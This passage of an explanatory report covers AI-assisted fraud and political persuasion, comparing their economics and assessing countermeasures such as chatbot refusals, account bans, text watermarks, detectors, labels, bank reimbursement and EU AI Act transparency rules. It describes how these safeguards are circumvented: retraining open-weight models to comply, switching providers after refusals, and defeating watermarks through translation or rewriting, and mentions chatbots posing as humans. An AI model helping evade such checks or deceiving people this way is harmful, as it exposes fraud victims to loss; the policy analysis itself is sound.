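In romance-baiting, fake faces support the written conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds routinely used face-swapping software on short video calls to convince people that their new friend was real. Compounds have also used stand-ins, and would probably hire more of them if they didn't have the software, but the scam could not happen without the written conversation. Family emergency scams, by contrast, rely almost entirely on the voice.

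Scammers can also use a trusted identity without imitating anyone's voice. One woman in the survey lost money after someone took over a friend's social media account and used it to ask her for $60. The request seemed normal because her friend sometimes did ask for money.

### What still limits fraud?

Fraud requires someone to collect the money, and Herley observes that "few programs output cash". Criminals steal millions of bank passwords, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit "money mules", people who pass stolen funds on. If the bank can reverse the payment, the scammer earns nothing.

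Criminals can get around this by persuading victims to send the money themselves, which makes persuasion more valuable because the victim then does part of the mule's job. Victims sent the money themselves in 49% of the scams in Gallup's survey, most often through payment apps. In two-thirds of all the scams, the victim recovered nothing. Cryptocurrency also helps criminals because payments are hard to reverse. Over half of the losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

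The compounds still rely on people for this stage. Once a worker has won someone's trust, a senior colleague takes over, runs the fake investment and deals with any resistance. Insiders said they wouldn't trust a machine with it, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. The same senior staff also handle the laundering. If models brought in many more victims ready to invest, the senior staff might become the new bottleneck.

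Scammers also have to get their messages delivered. When Heiding and colleagues tested real spam for their control group, many email programs blocked it, and they had to keep rewriting it until it got through. A model can write many variations of a message, which should help against filters that look for known text, but it doesn't make a new sender's address look trustworthy. Banks and online platforms can interrupt scams at other points too.

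### Why does fraud pay when political persuasion doesn't?

Imagine that a swindler sent as many texts as the Wisconsin campaign and got the same share of replies, and that 0.5% of those people paid $2,000, as in the invented example. The takings would be

1,100,000 × 0.009 × 0.005 × $2,000 ≈ $99,000

from about 50 victims. At $0.50 each, the conversations would cost about $5,000, though the swindler would also have to pay for the texts. Fifty votes would almost never change an election, and a candidate who falls one vote short gets nothing for the votes she won. A swindler keeps the money from every success.

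The cost of getting people's attention is also less of an obstacle to fraud. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 for each political conversation they started through advertisements. A scammer who expected to make $10 from each conversation could pay that and still keep more than $6. Scams that began on social media accounted for larger reported losses in 2025 than those that began through any other contact method, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

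We can learn little about fraud from experiments on political persuasion. They measure how much a chatbot changes people's views on average, and a campaign needs that average to be large. But a swindler can make money from a message that almost everyone ignores, as long as one person in several thousand believes it. Those few people may be short of money, unusually lonely or busy that day, and an experiment with a few hundred volunteers could easily include none of them.

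The damage is also concentrated on those few. In Gallup's survey, 21% of people in affected households said the scam had caused severe financial hardship, as did 28% of those in affected households with incomes below $80,000.

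## What reduces the harm?

For a scam to work, someone has to write a message and get it to a reader, who must then believe it and pay. Propaganda needs all of these steps except the payment. Measures that target the writing are the easiest to evade. The measures with the best evidence of success target payments, where it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the message.

### Can AI companies stop the writing?

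Companies that run chatbots train them to refuse some requests, and they close the accounts of people who misuse them.

Refusals work best when a request is plainly harmful, but even then they are unreliable, as the conspiracy-theory experiments and the fake tax notice showed. Much of what a scammer needs also looks innocent. A request to translate "I enjoyed talking to you yesterday" into Portuguese could come from a romance scammer or from someone with a sincere interest in the recipient, and the text gives a model no basis for distinguishing them.

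Account bans partly solve this problem, because investigators can look at everything an account does. An ordinary friendly message becomes suspicious when one account sends it to forty strangers under six names. However, a banned user can move to another company's model. The smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

Neither tool works on open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to comply with any request, and the developer has no account to close and can't recall the copies. The best open models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, but weaker models are good enough for fraud and propaganda. GPT-3 wrote propaganda nearly as persuasive as the original articles, and freely available models wrote the personalised emails in the German phishing test.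 Even if companies stopped publishing models, people could still use the existing copies for both purposes.

Making chatbots less sycophantic, or telling them to use only accurate arguments, protects a company's ordinary users but doesn't constrain someone who writes the chatbot's instructions.

### Do companies test for persuasion?

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the most serious risks of its models. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI was not supposed to release a model that scored above "medium" on any of these risks with safeguards in place. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o as medium for persuasion.

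In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. The new version covers a risk only if it meets several conditions. Among other things, the harm could be severe (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and would be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

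This is easier to defend for politics than for fraud. The effect of a political conversation mostly fades within months, and opponents can answer its arguments, whereas most fraud victims never get their money back. But fraud does its damage through many small thefts, and nobody knows how much any one model adds, so a framework designed for sudden catastrophes will miss it.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks in its own framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess in their most capable models. OpenAI signed that code, so it still has to consider the risk.

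Testing an open model before release also doesn't show how persuasive it could become. Even if it scores low, other people can make it more persuasive later, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

### How does a text watermark work?

The next chance to intervene is when the message reaches a platform, a mail filter or a reader. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise a model's output. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations*, when Claude has several equally natural ways to continue a sentence, a secret key influences which one it picks. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

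In a simplified scheme, the key marks half of the options as "favoured" each time the model chooses a word. About 50% of the words in ordinary text will be favoured by chance. If the model picks favoured words 60% of the time, a detector with the key can count them and calculate how likely such a high count would be in ordinary text.

| Text | Favoured words expected in ordinary text | Expected in this text | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
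|---|---|---|---|
| 50 choices | 25 | 30 | 10% |
| 200 choices | 100 | 120 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 choices | 500 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |
| 200 choices, half of them rewritten | 100 | 110 | 9% |

Short or heavily rewritten texts are hard to identify as AI-generated. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content exempts texts of under 200 tokens (about 150 words), according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). This exemption covers most text messages, comments and social media posts, and many phishing emails. TechRepublic's *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* reports that translating a text can make its mark undetectable.

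The person who receives a suspicious letter may also be unable to check it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers can use its detector, though the company plans to widen access. Each company's detector looks for that company's own mark, and the code gives its signatories until February 2027 to make their systems work together. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Someone running an open model can leave the watermark out.

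### Can software or platforms catch it instead?

Detection software looks for habits of style, so it doesn't need the writer's cooperation. Early versions were poor. OpenAI's own detector, released in January 2023, caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are machine-written. It would correctly flag 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 of the other 900, so only

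26 ÷ (26 + 81) ≈ 24%

of its accusations would be right. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Another 2023 test found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers.

Detectors of machine-written text have improved a great deal since then. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. But even an accurate detector can't determine whether a message is honest.

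Proof of personhood checks the account instead of the text. A trusted body, such as a government office, gives each person one digital credential. The person can use it to show a website that they are real without revealing who they are, and the website can refuse to accept the same credential twice. This would work well against false consensus. The opponent of the housing scheme who added 20 invented residents would need 20 real people to lend their credentials. Proof of personhood would do less against fraud, because criminals can buy credentials or take them from trafficked workers, and a real person can still paste in a model's words.

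Platforms already remove fake accounts, which makes it harder for propagandists to reach an audience, the thing they lack most. But removal can come too late, as when the false video about James Talarico spread widely before X suspended the account that posted it.

### Does an AI label weaken an argument?

If a message reaches readers, a label could at least tell them that a machine wrote it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Everyone rated their support for the policy before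 and after reading.

In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Messages with an AI label moved it 0.11 points more than those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the effect. Participants also judged the labelled message just as accurate and were just as willing to share it. Most participants (92%) believed what the label said about the author, so they had not ignored it.

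This makes sense if a text persuades mainly through its claims. A reader who learns that a machine wrote "rents here rose by 12% last year" still has to consider the claim, and the label doesn't show whether it is true. In this experiment, the researchers had corrected any factual errors, so ignoring a claim because of its label would have been a mistake.

The label in Gallegos's experiment also called the model an expert, which is more flattering than most real labels would be, and few people have firm views on the topics used. Among older people in the experiment, messages labelled as AI-written were about 3 points less persuasive than those labelled as human-written. Other research is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which readers found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written.

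Labels should matter more when the reader is relying on who is speaking. An AI label would have destroyed the credibility of the invented trauma counsellor on Reddit, and it would do the same to a romance scammer's chatbot. Gallegos and colleagues also expect labels to weaken messages more when those messages try to sound human. But people who use AI to pose as humans are the least likely to label its output.

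### Do warnings and training help?

A general warning does little, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand found when they told people beforehand that a chatbot would try to change their minds. Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first read it seems to work better against the effect of repetition on belief, but researchers tested this on single sentences, not conversations.

Phishing training has also had disappointing results. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails less often than untrained ones, but the difference was less than 2 percentage points. Many closed the training page almost immediately.

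Part of the problem may be the advice people learn. Telling them to look for spelling mistakes now does more harm than good, because it makes a polished message seem safe. A fixed procedure doesn't depend on how the message reads or on a talent for spotting lies. Before changing the account, the employer who lost his payroll money could have rung the employee on a number he already had, but he would have had to follow that rule on a day when he was too busy to think.

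### Can banks stop the payment?

Britain has tried several ways to protect people tricked into making a bank transfer. One, introduced in October 2024, lets banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to ask questions and the customer time to calm down. The delay should work best against scams that depend on urgency, such as a false security alert. It may help less when a victim has trusted an online friend for two months, because they may still trust that friend three days later.

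Banks also use Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. It could have caught the payroll scam, because the account probably didn't belong to the employee. It can't help if the victim means to pay the account holder, and a scammer can explain away a mismatch, for instance by saying the account belongs to the firm's accountant.

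The most ambitious measure makes banks pay for scams they fail to stop. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of these scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Charging the receiving bank matters because it provides the account where the criminals collect the money, and it usually paid nothing before the rule.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out whether it worked.

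| | 2023, before the rule | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments a month | About 40,000 | About 35,000 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Value of scam payments | – | Down 21%, or £73 million a year |

The rule covered every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics attributes at least part of the fall to the rule because the fall was largest at the firms that started with the most fraud, and because firms said the rule had led them to strengthen their controls. The larger fall at those firms is weaker evidence than it seems, since firms often improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

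The evaluation also provides little evidence about long scams, where a language model's ability to hold a conversation may help criminals most. Victims of investment fraud may not realise for months that they have lost their money, so many of their claims had not arrived when the researchers collected the data.

Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The rule costs banks an estimated £44–56 million a year, so the net benefit is

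£73 million − £44–56 million = £17–29 million.

Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for scams that victims have probably not reported yet, and subtracts £39 million for the rise in international scams, in case the rule caused all of it. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the rule is worthwhile because they expect fraud would otherwise have grown, partly due to AI. That is plausible, but they couldn't measure it.

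For victims, the improvement is clearer. In the 18 months to March 2026, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost to scams that the rule covers, according to the PSR (2026). (The 65% in the table is lower because it includes scams outside the rule.) Banks rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, which limits how many could be taking more risks because they expect to be reimbursed.

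Reimbursement doesn't take anything from the criminal unless it leads banks to block more payments. In the invented example from the discussion of fraud, each reply to a scam message brought in $10 and a machine conversation cost $0.50. If banks blocked 21% of the money, the scammer would still make

$10 × 0.79 − $0.50 = $7.40.

Banks would have to block 95% of payments to make the scam unprofitable, but only 21% if each conversation cost $8 in human labour. Cheap conversations therefore make scammers harder to deter, although each blocked payment still saves a victim's money.

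Banks also can't do much about where scams begin. The PSR says that technology and telephone companies must help prevent them, and plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to find victims.

### What does the law require in December 2026?

The main new duties are the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. The amendment's only change to the transparency rules was to give older systems four extra months to start marking their output.

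| Who | Duty | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and AI agents | Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
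| Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text on matters of public interest | Disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

Companies that break these Article 50 rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since February 2025, a separate article of the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause significant harm.

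The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what the duties cover. A campaign chatbot like the one in Wisconsin would have to identify itself to European voters. The French agency's fake news sites would have to label their articles unless a knowledgeable person had checked the facts, not just the grammar. A personal email needs no visible label because private correspondence doesn't count as published text. People who use AI for purely personal purposes also have no duty to label what they post.

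Article 50 also applies to complete systems released under open-source licences, but not to the models inside them, so a person who downloads a model and builds a chatbot around it becomes responsible for marking the output as AI-generated. Social media companies that only carry other people's content have no duties under Article 50, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve the marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, including from disinformation.

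These rules mostly affect companies that want to obey the law. A fine for failing to label content won't deter a swindler who is already committing a crime. The marking rule can still catch a careless swindler, because the provider adds the watermark whether or not the user wants it.

### What do these measures cost honest people?

A watermark can cast suspicion on people who wrote their own text. The EU guidelines don't require a mark for grammar correction or translation, but Claude's watermark may appear on human writing that it only proofread or translated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Students writing in a second language are more likely to need that help. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that the mark can't show how a person used AI or whether they did anything wrong.

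Some measures also threaten anonymous speech more than others do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) explains that Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. Proof of personhood could in principle protect anonymity too, but a dissident would have to trust whoever issues the credential, which might be the government she is criticising. If she refused to get one, she could be unable to post at all.

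Limits on persuasion itself would interfere most with legitimate uses. The ability that lets a chatbot promote a conspiracy theory also lets it debunk one or raise money for charity. A candidate with little money may want help making an honest case. If a company made its chatbot less persuasive by having it give fewer facts, people seeking information would learn less, while anyone with an open model could still use it to persuade.
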